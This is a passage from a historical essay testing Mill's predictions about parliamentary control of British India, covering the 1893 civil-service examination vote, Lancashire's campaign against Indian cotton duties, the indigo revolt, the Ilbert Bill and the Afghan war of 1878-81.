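The Liberal government opposed the motion. George Russell, the junior minister for India, argued that English schools and universities formed the character that rulers needed. He feared that the candidates likely to succeed in India would not command the respect of its "warlike tribes". Sir George Chesney, a former member of the Viceroy's government, said the service would fill with Bengalis, and that Bengal's 70 million people had never produced a successful administrator. Curzon, a Conservative who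 also opposed the plan, said the Act of 1870 already let the government appoint an Indian to any post. Naoroji called out that the Act was a dead letter.

One stronger argument for the opponents was that a commission on the Indian public services had rejected simultaneous examinations in 1887. Allen said its three Hindu members had disagreed with part of its reasoning, but its three Muslim members had not. He thought an examination based on English education would favour a small group of Hindus and Parsis over everyone else. Paul answered that if the government wanted to limit some posts, it should do so openly, rather than declare all of them open to Indians and then impose conditions that English candidates would never accept.

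The House supported Paul by 84 votes to 76, with fewer than a quarter of its 670 members voting. The following Monday, Lord Randolph Churchill, a former Secretary of State, asked for another debate because "a very thin House" had carried the resolution. Henry Labouchere, a radical MP, asked whether the Prime Minister knew that Churchill had not thought it worth coming to vote (Hansard).

### Why the government did not carry it out

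The resolution had no legal force, so the government had to decide whether to act on it. William Gladstone, the Prime Minister, referred it to the Government of India and asked how, and under what conditions, it could be carried out. Arthur Balfour, the Conservative leader in the Commons, asked whether this obliged the Government of India to carry it out in some form. Gladstone replied that the Government of India could make whatever observations it liked, according to Hansard's *Indian Civil Service Examinations*. The Government of India had already rejected the idea, and this reply left it free to do so again.

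Lord Kimberley, the Secretary of State, signed the despatch on 22 June. MPs did not receive copies until 18 July, a delay the government blamed on the printers (Hansard). The Government of India's reply had arrived by early December, but the junior minister could not say when the House would see it. The papers appeared on 10 May 1894, after a new Secretary of State, Henry Fowler, had made the decision. In his despatch of 19 April, he found "insuperable objections" to simultaneous examinations and upheld the existing system, in which Indians could win some of the higher posts by doing well in lower ones. The government told the Commons that it would neither carry out the resolution nor ask the House to withdraw it (Hansard).

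The members who had won the vote could not force the government to obey it. Montagu and Chelmsford noted that ministers had also declined to act on Commons resolutions of 1889 and 1891 about the Indian opium trade.

### Was Parliament interfering in the wrong place?

The 1893 resolution does not fit Mill's expectation that Parliament would interfere out of ignorance or English prejudice. Naoroji and Wedderburn knew India well, the Congress had been asking for the change since 1885, and the proposal came from members of the Council of India, the kind of experts Mill trusted. Chesney, who argued from his experience as an official, expressed some of the plainest prejudice in the debate.

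It is harder to say whether the resolution would have benefited Indians as a whole. Allen was right that it would mainly have helped those who could afford an English education. But the London examination favoured an even smaller group, and the government could have met his objection by reserving some places for other communities. Its refusal protected the careers of British officials at least as much as it protected Muslims or the people of the north. Wedderburn told the House that Parliament had left the decision to "a clique of officials" whose interests were opposed to those of the Indian candidates. Mill had overlooked the same conflict of interest when he trusted retired officials to advise the minister.

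The vote also does not prove that Parliament would have governed India wisely. Only 160 members took part, both front benches opposed the motion, and a fuller House might have defeated it. Campbell, who usually sided with Indians, had warned in 1891 that more debate might do harm, because Lancashire's manufacturers would use it to press for laws against their Indian competitors.

Mill was also wrong to expect the minister to give way to anyone who could threaten him with a debate. Naoroji and his friends got a debate and won the vote, but ministers ignored the resolution. Naoroji and his friends lacked a large block of voters in Britain who cared about the result. Montagu and Chelmsford defended the ministers on the ground that the House would not have insisted on the resolution after further thought. But they also recommended recruiting part of the civil service in India, and examinations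 began there in 1922, twenty-nine years after the Commons had voted for them.

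## Did British manufacturers and settlers get their way?

Ministers could ignore the Commons vote of 1893 on civil service examinations because few British voters cared about the result, but Lancashire's cotton trade was much harder to ignore. An MP told the House in 1877, according to Hansard, that a quarter of Britain's cotton exports went to India, more than to the whole of continental Europe. India taxed this cloth on arrival, and MPs of both parties from the mill towns wanted the tax abolished. If Mill was right that ministers would give way to whoever could make trouble for them in Parliament, the tax should not have lasted long.

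### The campaign against the cotton duty

After the rebellion, the Government of India needed money and put duties of up to 20 per cent on almost every import. According to Hansard, Sir George Chesney told the Commons in 1895 that a new finance minister soon cut the rate to 10 per cent, and that it later fell to 7½ and then 5. He also said that nobody in Britain had complained about the high rates. This is doubtful, because the historian Peter Harnetty, in *The Imperialism of Free Trade*, lists changes to the Indian tariff under pressure from Lancashire among the features of mid-century British policy.

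By the 1870s Lancashire also had competitors in India. An MP counted eleven cotton factories in the Bombay Presidency in 1871 and forty-one in 1875. They mostly made coarse cloth, while Lancashire was strongest in finer goods. In 1874 Manchester's merchants complained to Lord Salisbury, the new Secretary of State, that the 5 per cent duty protected these mills.

Lord Northbrook, the Viceroy, did not want to lose the revenue from the cotton duty. In the year to March 1876 it raised £872,146, nearly half of everything India collected on imports other than salt. His Tariff Act of August 1875 kept the duty and also taxed imported long-fibred raw cotton, which the Bombay mills needed to copy Lancashire's finer cloth. Salisbury was not satisfied and pressed for repeal. According to The Spectator's *Lord Salisbury's New Policy*, people in India fully believed that the dispute had caused Northbrook's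 resignation. Lord Halifax, the former Sir Charles Wood, asked to see what the members of the Council of India had written about the dispute.

Lancashire took the matter to the Commons on 10 July 1877. Hugh Birley, a Manchester MP, moved that the duties were protective and that India should repeal them "without delay". So few members were there at the start that officials had to check whether forty were present. Lord George Hamilton, the junior minister for India, warned that nothing could be more impolitic than to suggest that a well-represented part of England mattered more than an unrepresented India. He then accepted the motion with one addition, that repeal should come "so soon as the financial condition of India will permit". The House agreed without a vote.

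Henry Fawcett, the MP who specialised in Indian finance, thought this condition made the motion harmless. He pointed out that India was about to borrow £8.5 million, and said that no tax there satisfied the people as well as the import duties. He also called the government's wording "very elastic", and was soon proved right.

### Lytton overrules his council

In 1877 India's finance minister, Sir John Strachey, said that India could not afford to give up any source of income, according to Hansard's *Petition Observations*. By early 1879 the Government of India was fighting a war in Afghanistan and expected a large deficit. Lord Lytton, Northbrook's successor, nevertheless removed the duty that March from plain cloth made of yarn no finer than "30s". Spinners graded yarn by its count, the number of 840-yard hanks that weighed a pound, so finer yarn had a higher count.

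Lytton did this against the majority of his executive council. An Act of 1833 allowed a Governor-General to overrule his council only on measures that essentially affected the safety, tranquillity or interests of British India. Hansard records that Sir George Campbell, the former governor of Bengal, asked whether a tax cut for cotton goods met this test. Stanhope's *Copy of Dissents recorded by the Members of the Council* (1879), an eleven-page paper, brought the councillors' objections to Parliament. Mill had wanted London to copy the Viceroy's council, but here the council's objections gave Parliament evidence without preventing the loss of revenue.

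The Secretary of State in London had encouraged Lytton. According to Hansard, the junior minister, Edward Stanhope, told the Commons on 1 May that Lytton had acted with the government's "knowledge and approval". A week later he explained that the Secretary of State had sent this approval in "a confidential telegram". The Council of India had not seen it. When Sir William Harcourt asked how this complied with the Act of 1858, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Sir Stafford Northcote, replied that the telegrams counted as private letters. He said that the Duke of Argyll and Salisbury had both treated such telegrams the same way. The Council was divided when it later considered the reduction. Its binding vote covered the spending of revenue, so it had no clear power to stop a minister from giving up a tax.

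Lancashire wanted more. William Briggs, an MP for Blackburn, had put down a motion to abolish the duty completely before Lytton acted, and the Commons debated it in April. Briggs said that mills were closing and that trade was the worst since 1826. He said that Lytton's concession would help only 2,000 looms, because most of Lancashire's trade was in cloth made from slightly finer yarn. He also argued that the duty hurt Indians, who paid more for their clothes so that Bombay's shareholders could make a profit.

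According to Hansard, the House voted by 239 to 19 to keep his statement that the duty was unjust to "the Indian consumer and the English producer" and should be abolished. It then rejected, by 166 to 84, his claim that the Afghan War was no excuse for delay. MPs objected to an ending that approved of Lytton's reduction, so Northcote proposed that the House accept the reduction, rather than approve of it, as a step towards the total abolition "to which Her Majesty's Government are pledged". His wording left out the earlier condition about India's finances.

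Campbell called the reduction dishonest. He believed the promise to end the duties rested on "English political grounds" and not on India's interests, but he had accepted it because the resolution of 1877 delayed this until India could afford the loss. In his view, the government was now breaking that agreement. Another MP, Baring, protested that India was borrowing £12 million while giving away £200,000 a year. Fawcett noted that the colony of Victoria charged 20 per cent on British manufactures without facing this kind of attack.

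India abolished the rest of the cotton duty in 1882, along with nearly all its other import duties. The Liberals were then in office, Lord Ripon was Viceroy, and the Secretary of State, Lord Hartington, sat for a Lancashire constituency. But this time India had a surplus and needed no new tax to replace the lost revenue. The repeal is therefore weaker evidence of pressure than the reduction of 1879, when a minister and a Viceroy helped Lancashire even though India could not afford it.

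### The duty returns

India paid many of its bills in London in sterling but collected its taxes in silver rupees, which were losing value. Early in 1894 the Government of India expected a deficit of 30 million rupees and asked to bring back import duties of 5 per cent, including one on cotton. Lord Kimberley, the Secretary of State, allowed the duties on other goods but refused the one on cotton. All the members of the Council of India protested against exempting cotton. Kimberley's successor, Henry Fowler, told the Commons that without the cotton duty the Government of India had suspended its provision against famine, cut its grants to the provinces and still budgeted for a small deficit.

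The rupee kept falling, and in December 1894 Fowler agreed to a duty of 5 per cent on imported cotton yarn and cloth. He insisted on an excise, a tax on goods made inside the country, so that the duty would not protect Indian mills. The mills had to pay 5 per cent on any yarn they spun finer than 20s.

Suppose Lancashire can deliver a bale of cloth to Bombay for 100 rupees, and an Indian mill can make the same cloth for 101. Without taxes, buyers choose the Lancashire cloth. A 5 per cent import duty raises its price to 105, so the Indian mill can win the sale even though its costs are higher. The mill can also charge almost 105 and keep the difference, in which case the customer pays more and the government receives nothing. If the government also taxes the Indian cloth at 5 per cent, its price rises to 106.05. The Lancashire cloth is then cheaper again, and the government collects the tax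 whichever cloth people buy.

Fowler's excise fell on yarn rather than finished cloth, so it did not match the duty exactly. Philip Stanhope, the MP for Burnley, estimated that yarn made up 70 per cent of the cost of cloth. On that figure, a 5 per cent tax on yarn adds only 3.5 per cent to the price of the cloth. The Indian bale then costs about 104.54 rupees, compared with 105 for the Lancashire bale. The table applies the later rates to the same two bales.

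| Taxes in force | Lancashire bale (rupees) | Indian bale (rupees) | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (1882–94) | 100 | 101 | Lancashire |
| 5% duty; 5% excise on Indian yarn (1894) | 105 | 104.54 | Indian |
| 3.5% duty; 3.5% excise on Indian cloth (1896) | 103.50 | 104.54 | Lancashire |
| 7.5% duty; 3.5% excise (1917) | 107.50 | 104.54 | Indian |
| 11% duty; no excise (1926) | 111 | 101 | Indian |

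The example assumes that both mills made the same cloth, which they seldom did. Fowler said that nearly 80 per cent of the yarn spun in Indian mills was 20s or coarser, and only 1.5 per cent was finer than 30s. Lancashire had almost stopped sending coarse yarn. Its shipments to Bombay of plain yarn below 24s had fallen from a peak of 1.89 million lb to 8,500 lb, and most of this fall came before repeal. Lancashire did not win the trade back during the twelve duty-free years after 1882.

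### The vote of February 1895 and what followed it

Sir Henry James, the MP for Bury, attacked the new duty on 21 February 1895. He complained that Fowler had consulted nobody in Lancashire, and that British officials in India had joined the Bombay mill owners to get it. He said the officials wanted compensation for their losses on the falling rupee. His evidence was a speech by an Indian member of the Viceroy's legislative council, who had accused the officials of much the same thing. Chesney replied that the officials who had decided the matter had no personal interest in the compensation.

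Fowler answered that opinion in India was united as never before, and that Britain could hardly forbid India a 5 per cent duty when Canada charged 25 per cent on some cotton yarns. He said that since India elected nobody to the House, "Every Member of this House" was "a Member for India". Dadabhai Naoroji begged MPs not to let India learn by telegram the next morning that the motion had passed. Sir Frederick Milner, a Conservative, said he thought the government thoroughly pernicious but would vote with it on this motion.

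James lost by 304 votes to 109. The Spectator's *News of the Week* reported a belief that Fowler's speech had changed votes, which speeches seldom did. The Commons had held a well-informed debate on India and refused a powerful British industry, an outcome Mill's forecast did not allow for.

Within a year, however, Lancashire had recovered much of what it had lost. Fowler had promised to correct the excise if anyone could show that it still protected Indian mills. His government fell in June. Philip Stanhope said in Hansard's *Import Duties on Indian Cotton* that posters all over Lancashire at the general election asked people to vote for repeal of the cotton duties. George Whiteley, a Unionist mill owner who sat for Stockport, called the issue "a bread-and-butter question" and said he would vote against any government, including his own, that kept the duties. Both men had reason to exaggerate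 the issue's effect, and another member shouted "No" when Stanhope described the posters.

The new Secretary of State was Lord George Hamilton, who had voted with James. In August he told the Commons, according to Hansard, that the February vote had approved the duties, but only because of Fowler's undertaking. In February 1896, with his agreement, the Government of India freed yarn from tax, cut the duty on imported cloth to 3.5 per cent, and taxed all cloth woven in Indian mills at the same rate, including the coarse kinds that Fowler had exempted. A year earlier Fowler had said that taxing these would be "a grievous and an oppressive direct tax" on the poorest Indians.

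Lancashire therefore got a lower duty and a heavier tax on its competitors despite losing the vote in the Commons, whereas the supporters of simultaneous examinations won their vote in 1893 and gained nothing. Ministers' decisions about India depended less on the result of a Commons vote than on who would remember it at the next election.

### How Lancashire lost

Indian mills paid the excise for thirty years, and Indian nationalists treated it as proof that Britain governed the country for its own benefit. During the First World War the Government of India took on £100 million of Britain's war costs and needed more revenue. In 1917 it raised the duty on imported cloth to 7.5 per cent and left the excise at 3.5 per cent. Lancashire protested, but Austen Chamberlain, the Secretary of State, refused to give way and the Commons supported him. The increase was hard to oppose because a wartime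 government could present the money as India's contribution to the war.

The reforms of 1919 made the change permanent. A parliamentary committee recommended that the Secretary of State should normally stay out of tariff questions when the Government of India and its new, mostly elected legislature agreed. When the duty rose to 11 per cent in 1921, Edwin Montagu told a Lancashire deputation that he could not interfere. India suspended the excise in December 1925 and abolished it the next year. The Auckland Star's *Indian Cotton Duty* (1925) reported that Lancashire's MPs expected a serious blow to their industry but thought that "no effective protest will be possible". They had about as many votes in the Commons as before, but an elected body in India now had a recognised say in tariffs, which ministers could cite when refusing them.

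### Pressure or belief?

Historians disagree about why ministers gave way before 1917. Harnetty emphasises pressure from the manufacturers. Ira Klein's *English Free Traders and Indian Tariffs, 1874–96* (1971) questions the established view that Manchester manufacturers simply used Indian policy to serve themselves. The other explanation is that ministers sincerely believed in free trade, as did most British politicians of the time.

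There is good evidence that opponents of India's cotton duties sincerely believed in free trade. A. J. Mundella, whose constituency of Sheffield was not a cotton town, wanted the duty on cotton goods abolished in 1879 because he thought it was drawing Indian capital into an industry that could not survive without it. Salisbury feared that the longer India protected its mills, the harder it would become to stop. In 1882 Ripon's government removed the duties on other goods as well as cotton.

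Belief in free trade does not explain the timing, though. In 1879 India also taxed its rice exports. Fawcett thought this tax was much worse, but the Commons passed no resolution against it. Belief in free trade also does not explain why Kimberley allowed duties on nearly everything except cotton in 1894. Fowler quoted Richard Cobden, the hero of the free traders, who had said he wanted to end protective duties, not customs houses. By that standard, an import duty with an equal excise was acceptable, but many Lancashire MPs still demanded complete repeal.

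The settlement of 1896 is the best test. Ministers could have removed any remaining protection for coarse Indian cloth by letting in coarse foreign cloth free of duty. Whiteley had suggested something similar, and on Fowler's figures it would have cost India very little. Ministers chose to tax the Indian cloth instead. Officials had a practical reason to avoid exemptions, because the line drawn at 30s yarn in 1879 had led to arguments at the customs house over which cloth was coarse. But Hamilton also cut the duty on Lancashire's fine cloth, and he had no reason to do that for the sake of India's finances.

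Lancashire's belief in free trade weakened when it stopped being useful to the county. *Lancashire Conservatives, Tariff Reform and Indian Responsible Government* (2016) finds that India's tariffs from 1917 gradually moved the county's Conservatives away from free trade, and that by 1931 they supported preferential duties within the empire. Most likely, ministers had earlier been willing to abolish the duty because they believed in free trade, while Lancashire's votes determined when they did it and which goods came first.

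It is less clear how much harm the policy did. India's mills grew with and without the duty. Henry Dodwell (1925), in *A Sketch of the History of India*, accepted that protection would have helped Indian industry develop faster, but thought much of the benefit would have gone to foreign investors. For Mill's forecast, the extent of the harm matters less than who made the decision. Ministers repeatedly put a British industry's wishes ahead of the advice of the Government of India, and in 1894 they did so against their entire Council.

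### The indigo planters

Mill had worried more about British settlers than about manufacturers, and he wrote during a dispute between settlers and peasants in Bengal. Planters there made blue dye from indigo, most of which peasants grew for them under contract. A planter paid the peasant an advance and later took the crop at a fixed low price. The price often did not cover the advance, so the peasant began the next season in debt and had to sow indigo again. Many planters enforced these contracts with beatings and imprisonment. In 1859 peasants across lower Bengal began refusing to sow, and by the following spring the refusal had become a mass revolt.

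The planters first went to the government in Calcutta. In March 1860 it passed a law that made breaking an indigo contract a criminal offence for that season, and set up a commission of inquiry. The commission, which included a planter, a missionary and an Indian landholders' representative, reported that the system was unsound and that the peasants grew indigo against their will. The planters still wanted a permanent criminal law, and in 1861 the Government of India introduced a bill that would have given them one.

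Wood, as Secretary of State, blocked the bill because he would not use criminal courts to enforce private bargains that one side had never freely made. The planters then did what Mill said settlers would do, and published an appeal to the British government, Parliament and people against Sir John Peter Grant, the Lieutenant-Governor of Bengal. They accused him of encouraging the peasants. Wood did not remove Grant, who served until 1862. Indigo growing largely collapsed in the districts where the revolt had been strongest.

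This case is clear evidence against Mill. The settlers had money, newspapers and friends in England, while the peasants had no vote anywhere. The official in India was ready to give way to the settlers, but Wood, the party politician in London, stopped him. Wood was unusually experienced, so his example may be a poor guide to how weaker ministers would have acted. The planters also had far fewer votes to offer than the cotton towns.

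Settlers did better when they dealt only with the authorities in India. A law of 1859 allowed magistrates to punish workmen who took an advance and then left, and tea planters in Assam used it widely. In *Considerations* (1861), Mill complained of men who wanted promotion "from the indigo factory" to the bench. In 1865 the Bengal legislature let some planters arrest runaway labourers themselves, without making them judges.

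### The Ilbert Bill

The settlers' greatest victory came in 1883. Indian magistrates in Calcutta, Bombay and Madras could already try Europeans for criminal offences, but in the country districts only a European magistrate or judge could do so. By the 1880s a few Indians who had passed the civil service examination were becoming senior enough to run districts. One of them, Behari Lal Gupta, pointed out in 1882 that as a magistrate in Calcutta he had been able to try Europeans, but would lose this power if he was promoted to a post outside the city.

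Ripon's government decided to end the distinction. In February 1883 its legal member, Courtenay Ilbert, introduced a bill to let Indian district magistrates, sessions judges and some other officers try Europeans. It would have affected only a handful of judges at first.

Europeans in Bengal were furious. Planters feared that Indian judges would hear their workers' complaints of assault, and speakers at a mass meeting in Calcutta said that Indian magistrates would endanger English women. The protesters founded a defence association, raised money and boycotted the receptions of the Viceroy, Ripon. Some discussed kidnapping him and putting him on a ship to England. Punch published a cartoon called "The Anglo-Indian Mutiny" (the British in India then called themselves Anglo-Indians). *Life of the First Marquess of Ripon* (Wolf, 1921) reprints it with its subtitle, "A Bad Example to the Elephant!"

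As Mill would have expected, the campaign reached Britain. The Times supported it, and Sir James Fitzjames Stephen, who had once held Ilbert's post, wrote to the paper that Britain ruled India by conquest and should not apologise for it. Lytton attacked the bill in the Lords. But Gladstone's government defended the bill, and the Commons never voted it down. Most of the effective pressure came from India, where many senior British officials also advised Ripon against the bill. He first limited it to district magistrates and sessions judges. In December, amid talk of riots in Calcutta, his government made a deal with the defence association.

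Under the resulting Act of January 1884, Indians in these two posts could try Europeans. In return, any European could demand a jury, at least half of it European or American, even in a district magistrate's court, where an Indian had no such right. Wolf, who calls the deal "The Concordat", is too generous in arguing that Ripon had not sacrificed any principle. The Act removed a racial distinction between judges, but it gave Europeans a new privilege as defendants. Planters who had assaulted their workers could now ask for a jury of their neighbours.

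Mill understood the settlers well, but the case does not show that a minister gave way to them to protect himself in Parliament. Although Hartington had made matters worse by failing to pass on Sir Henry Maine's warning, his successor, Kimberley, did not force Ripon to retreat. The settlers won in Calcutta, where an expert government feared disorder and many of its officials agreed with the settlers.

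### The Bible in government schools

Mill was also worried about the missionary societies, which had strong support in England after the rebellion. Many of their supporters believed that God had punished Britain for neglecting to spread Christianity, and wanted government schools in India to offer Bible lessons. The Queen's proclamation of November 1858 promised that her officials would not interfere with Indian religions. In April 1859 Lord Stanley, the first Secretary of State, told the Government of India to keep religious teaching out of class in its schools. Pupils could read the Bible in the school library and ask a teacher about it outside lessons, as they could under the Company.

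Although Wood hoped that Indians would become Christians, he kept this rule in government schools. The missionaries could run their own schools with public grants, which the Company's government had introduced in 1854. They had many more supporters in Britain than the indigo planters, so they probably failed because of the memory of the rebellion rather than a lack of votes. Ministers believed that another religious scare could lose them India, and they feared this more than pressure from bishops. Mill's warnings of 1858 had helped to spread that fear.

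### Who won, and when

| Dispute | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bible teaching, 1858–61 | Missionary societies lost | Ministers feared another revolt |
| Indigo contracts, 1860–61 | Planters lost in London | Wood overruled the Government of India |
| Cotton duty, 1874–82 | Lancashire won | Votes in Britain and belief in free trade |
| Ilbert Bill, 1883–84 | Settlers won most of what they wanted | Threat of disorder in Calcutta and support from officials |
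| Cotton duty, 1894–96 | Lancashire won a lower duty and a wider excise | A general election and a sympathetic minister |
| Cotton duty, 1917–26 | Lancashire lost | War finance, then an elected Indian legislature |

Mill's forecast holds best for the manufacturers, whom he had not mentioned in his main discussion of private interests. Ministers yielded most readily to an industry that could decide elections, and usually when the cost fell on Indian taxpayers without immediately endangering British rule. The indigo planters had friends and newspapers in England, but ministers did not simply yield to them. Mill had hoped that a body of experts would defend India against such interests. The Viceroy's council tried in 1879 and the Council of India in 1894, and both failed. Lancashire's manufacturers lost control of the tariff only after Indians gained a share in setting it.

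## Did British party politics decide Indian policy and appointments?

Cotton duties affected votes mainly in Lancashire, but in the general election of 1880 India was, for once, a leading issue across Britain. Disraeli's Conservative government had taken India into a war in Afghanistan, which the Liberals condemned. This war is the best evidence for Mill's prediction that the parties would use Indian questions against each other and that Indian policy would change with the ministry.

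### Permission for a war

Afghanistan lay between British India and the lands Russia was conquering in Central Asia, and British governments of both parties wanted to keep Russian influence out. Until the mid-1870s Viceroys mostly left the Afghans alone. Lord Lytton, whom Disraeli appointed Viceroy in 1876, wanted British agents in the country. In 1878 the Amir, Sher Ali, received a Russian mission and turned back a British one, and British troops invaded on 21 November.

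According to Hansard, the Act of 1858 barred ministers from using Indian revenue for military operations beyond the frontier without the consent of both Houses, except against invasion or "under other sudden and urgent necessity". Charles Newdegate, a Conservative MP, recalled that Parliament had passed this clause because Lord Palmerston had used Indian troops and money in a war with Persia. Hansard also records that Disraeli's government summoned Parliament specially in December 1878 to obtain this consent for the war in Afghanistan. The army had already been there for two weeks, so MPs could decide who paid for the war but could hardly prevent it.

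The government's resolution named no sum, and Hugh Childers, a Liberal, called it "an absolute and unlimited Vote of Credit on the Indian Exchequer", according to Hansard. Sir Stafford Northcote, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, replied that India should normally pay for wars with its immediate neighbours, because officials there would start more wars if Britain paid. Lyon Playfair, another Liberal, thought this check could not work in India. According to Hansard, he said that the officials and army officers paid no income tax, while most of the revenue came from poor people who had no say in whether there was a war. Several Liberals objected that the money would come out of new taxes that the government had promised to keep for famine relief.

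Henry Fawcett's amendment, which called the charge on India unjust, lost by 235 votes to 125. The Spectator reported that Lord Halifax, formerly Sir Charles Wood, moved an amendment against the government in the Lords and lost by 201 to 65.

The Council of India did no better than Parliament. On 9 December, Fawcett asked who had authorised the spending so far, since the Act required a majority vote of the Council (Hansard). Sir Erskine Perry, a member of the Council, had written six days earlier that this was its first chance to give an opinion on the war. He thought its position humiliating, but added that "it relieves us of all responsibility". Northcote relied on a former Liberal Lord Chancellor, who had said in 1869 that an order to declare war did not need the Council's assent, even though it would cost money. He also pointed out that a Liberal government had sent Indian troops to China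 soon after the Act passed. That government took fourteen months to send them but did not consult Parliament.

Newdegate voted against his own party. He said India needed a steady policy, which party ministers could not provide because they might lose office at any time. He also said the Secretary of State, without an independent body to restrain him, would be "a despot" with £50 million a year and an army of 200,000. Mill had made the same case, unsuccessfully, twenty years earlier. Newdegate called himself a disciple of Melvill, the Company's former Secretary.

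### Lytton leaves with his party

The war seemed to be over in May 1879, when a new Amir gave Britain control of several frontier districts and accepted a British resident in Kabul. In September Afghan soldiers killed the resident, Sir Louis Cavagnari. British troops occupied Kabul, and Lytton decided to break up Afghanistan. He wanted Kandahar, the main city of the south, to have its own ruler and a British garrison.

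William Gladstone, who had given up the Liberal leadership in 1875, attacked the war that November while campaigning for the Scottish seat of Midlothian. The Liberal Democrat History Group quotes him telling his audience that "the sanctity of life in the hill villages of Afghanistan" was as inviolable as their own. Biagini (2004) writes that many people suspected from the start that he wanted to take the party leadership from Lord Hartington and the premiership from Disraeli. By the end of April 1880 he had both. He may well have meant what he said about Afghanistan, but the war was also very useful to him politically.

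Lytton offered his resignation before the election was over. On 7 April he wrote that a Viceroy without the confidence of ministers could not negotiate with the Afghans, and that his successor should come quickly. Two weeks later he offered to stay until the cool season if he did not have to carry out measures he opposed. Before this offer reached London, he learned that the new government was sending his successor at once. When Lytton complained of "indecent haste", the government decided that he "should be left to do mischief for as short a time as possible". Wolf writes that the government wanted a quick change on party as well as political grounds, partly to appease its Radical supporters. Wolf's admission of a party motive carries weight because he admired Lytton's successor, but Lytton's first letter had also given a good reason for replacing him.

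The successor was Lord Ripon, a Liberal who, as Earl de Grey, had been Secretary of State for four months in 1866. Hartington took over the India Office.

### The withdrawal from Kandahar

At first Ripon changed less than the election had led people to expect. He continued Lytton's talks with Abdur Rahman, a member of the ruling family who had been living under Russian protection, and recognised him as Amir in July 1880. British troops then left Kabul, which Lytton's supporters wanted almost as much as the Liberals did. The parties disagreed about whether to keep Kandahar. A rival prince, Ayub Khan, had routed a British brigade near the city on 27 July, but Sir Frederick Roberts marched from Kabul and defeated him at the start of September, which left Britain in control of the city.

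Those who wanted to keep Kandahar said that it would be vital if Russia invaded, and that leaving would look like weakness. Their opponents thought an invasion unlikely and the garrison expensive, and they expected the Afghans to resent it. Hartington told Ripon that the decision depended entirely on the danger from Russia. He was uncertain about that danger, but thought that "the balance of opinion of reasonable men" favoured leaving. He therefore weighed the question on its merits, regardless of what his party had said at the election.

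The Government of India had little part in the decision. Ripon expected only one member of his council to support a complete withdrawal. The cabinet announced the decision in the Queen's Speech of January 1881, before the council had sent its opinions. Hartington wrote that the announcement had "satisfied our people". Members of the council then recorded their protests. The main exception was Evelyn Baring, the finance member, who had arrived after the change of government.

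In March Lytton moved a resolution against the withdrawal in the House of Lords (Hansard). It passed by 165 votes to 76, in what The Spectator called "an almost strictly party vote". Only three Liberals and two Conservatives voted against their party. In the Commons a similar motion lost by 336 to 216. According to Hansard, Northcote said it was madness to let Indian policy depend every six years "upon the result of a particular Election". Lord George Hamilton blamed the promises the Liberals had made in 1880. Both men had been ministers when Disraeli's government abandoned the Afghan policy of the previous Liberal Viceroy. The parties were also closer together than their votes suggested, since Hamilton admitted that he would have had grave doubts about holding Kandahar for ever and said the motion concerned only the timing.

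The last troops left in April. Ayub took the city that summer, much as the Conservatives had warned, but Abdur Rahman defeated him in September and later reunited the country.

Ripon also kept part of what Lytton had won. Before he left London, he had proposed holding Pishin and Sibi, two frontier districts within reach of Kandahar. Most of the cabinet wanted to give them up as well, and Ripon wrote sympathetically of Liberals who disliked keeping "a rag of the Lytton policy". Sir Robert Sandeman, who ran the districts, came home to argue for keeping them, and Hartington let Ripon decide. According to Wolf, later governments kept to Ripon's settlement in substance until the next Afghan war, in 1919. The parties replaced each other in office six times during that period.

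Both effects Mill predicted appeared in 1880 and 1881. The opposition used an Indian war to bring down a government, and the new government reversed the policy. But the parties had disagreed about Afghanistan for years, so MPs who voted with their party may have done so because they believed in its policy. Mill also assumed that such reversals would do harm, but this one ended an occupation that India would have had to pay for.

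### Who paid for the war

In December 1878 ministers told Parliament to expect the war to cost little more than £1 million by the following spring. In May 1880, according to Hansard, the official figures were £676,380 for the first financial year and £3.2 million for the second. By March 1881 Gladstone put the total cost at about £13 million, not counting the frontier railways.

Disraeli's government had lent India £2 million without interest for the Afghan war. Just before the election, Fawcett said this was not enough. He argued that India should not bear the whole cost of the war's second stage, since ministers had described the war as in the joint interests of England and India (Hansard). On 16 March 1881 Gladstone proposed that Britain pay £5 million by turning the loan into a gift and adding £3 million in instalments. He told the Commons that India could manage without the money but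 that the war had partly served European purposes (Hansard). *The Afghanistan War* in the Waikato Times carried a cable reporting that the House agreed the same day. India still had to pay about £8 million.

The Conservatives objected that a Viceroy who expected British help would be less careful about starting wars. Denzil Onslow said the grant owed more to "Party spite" than to policy. Sir George Campbell, a Liberal, wanted to raise the whole sum at once by adding threepence to the income tax. He thought most people who paid it were Conservatives, and he wanted those who had cheered for the war to "wince".

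The Liberals were less generous to India with wars of their own. In 1882 Gladstone's government sent Indian troops to Egypt and made India pay part of the cost, despite Ripon's protest. In 1886, back in office after a few months out of power, it kept Upper Burma, which the Conservatives had just annexed, and asked the Commons to charge that expedition to India too. The clause in the Act of 1858 forced ministers to explain themselves and made Perry's complaint public, but it did not stop a war or protect India's money by itself. India got £5 million back because the party that had opposed the Afghan war won an election.

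### How often did a new government change course?

Party leaders often said that India should be kept out of party conflict. One test of whether they meant it is how they treated Viceroys appointed by their opponents. Between 1859 and 1905 the government changed parties eleven times.

| Change of government | Viceroy | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1859, to the Liberals | Canning | Stayed until 1862 |
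| 1866, to the Conservatives | Lawrence | Stayed until 1869 |
| 1868, to the Liberals | Mayo, appointed but not yet in India | Took up the post in 1869 |
| 1874, to the Conservatives | Northbrook | Resigned in 1876 after disputes with London |
| 1880, to the Liberals | Lytton | Resigned with the government |
| 1885 and twice in 1886 | Dufferin | Stayed until 1888 |
| 1892, to the Liberals | Lansdowne | Stayed until 1894 |
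| 1895, to the Conservatives | Elgin | Stayed until 1899 |
| 1905, to the Liberals | Minto | Stayed until 1910 |

Lytton was the only viceroy who left because his party had lost an election, though Northbrook might have stayed longer under a Liberal government. Lord Minto, whom the Conservatives had appointed, worked with the Liberal John Morley for five years, and their joint reforms became known as the Morley-Minto reforms.

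When the governing party in Britain changed, Indian policies changed more often than Viceroys did. Ripon repealed a law of Lytton's that had let officials control newspapers in Indian languages. In June 1895 the Liberal cabinet decided to give up Chitral, a small state on the northern frontier, against the advice of Lord Elgin, the Viceroy it had appointed. The Conservatives took office within weeks and kept Chitral, and the following year they changed the cotton duties. Other policies survived a change of party, including the settlement of 1881, the annexation of Upper Burma and the partition of Bengal. Lord Curzon, a Conservative Viceroy, had divided Bengal in 1905 despite furious Indian protests. Many Bengalis hoped that a Liberal government would reunite it, but Morley told Parliament in 1906 that the partition was a settled fact, and it lasted until 1911.

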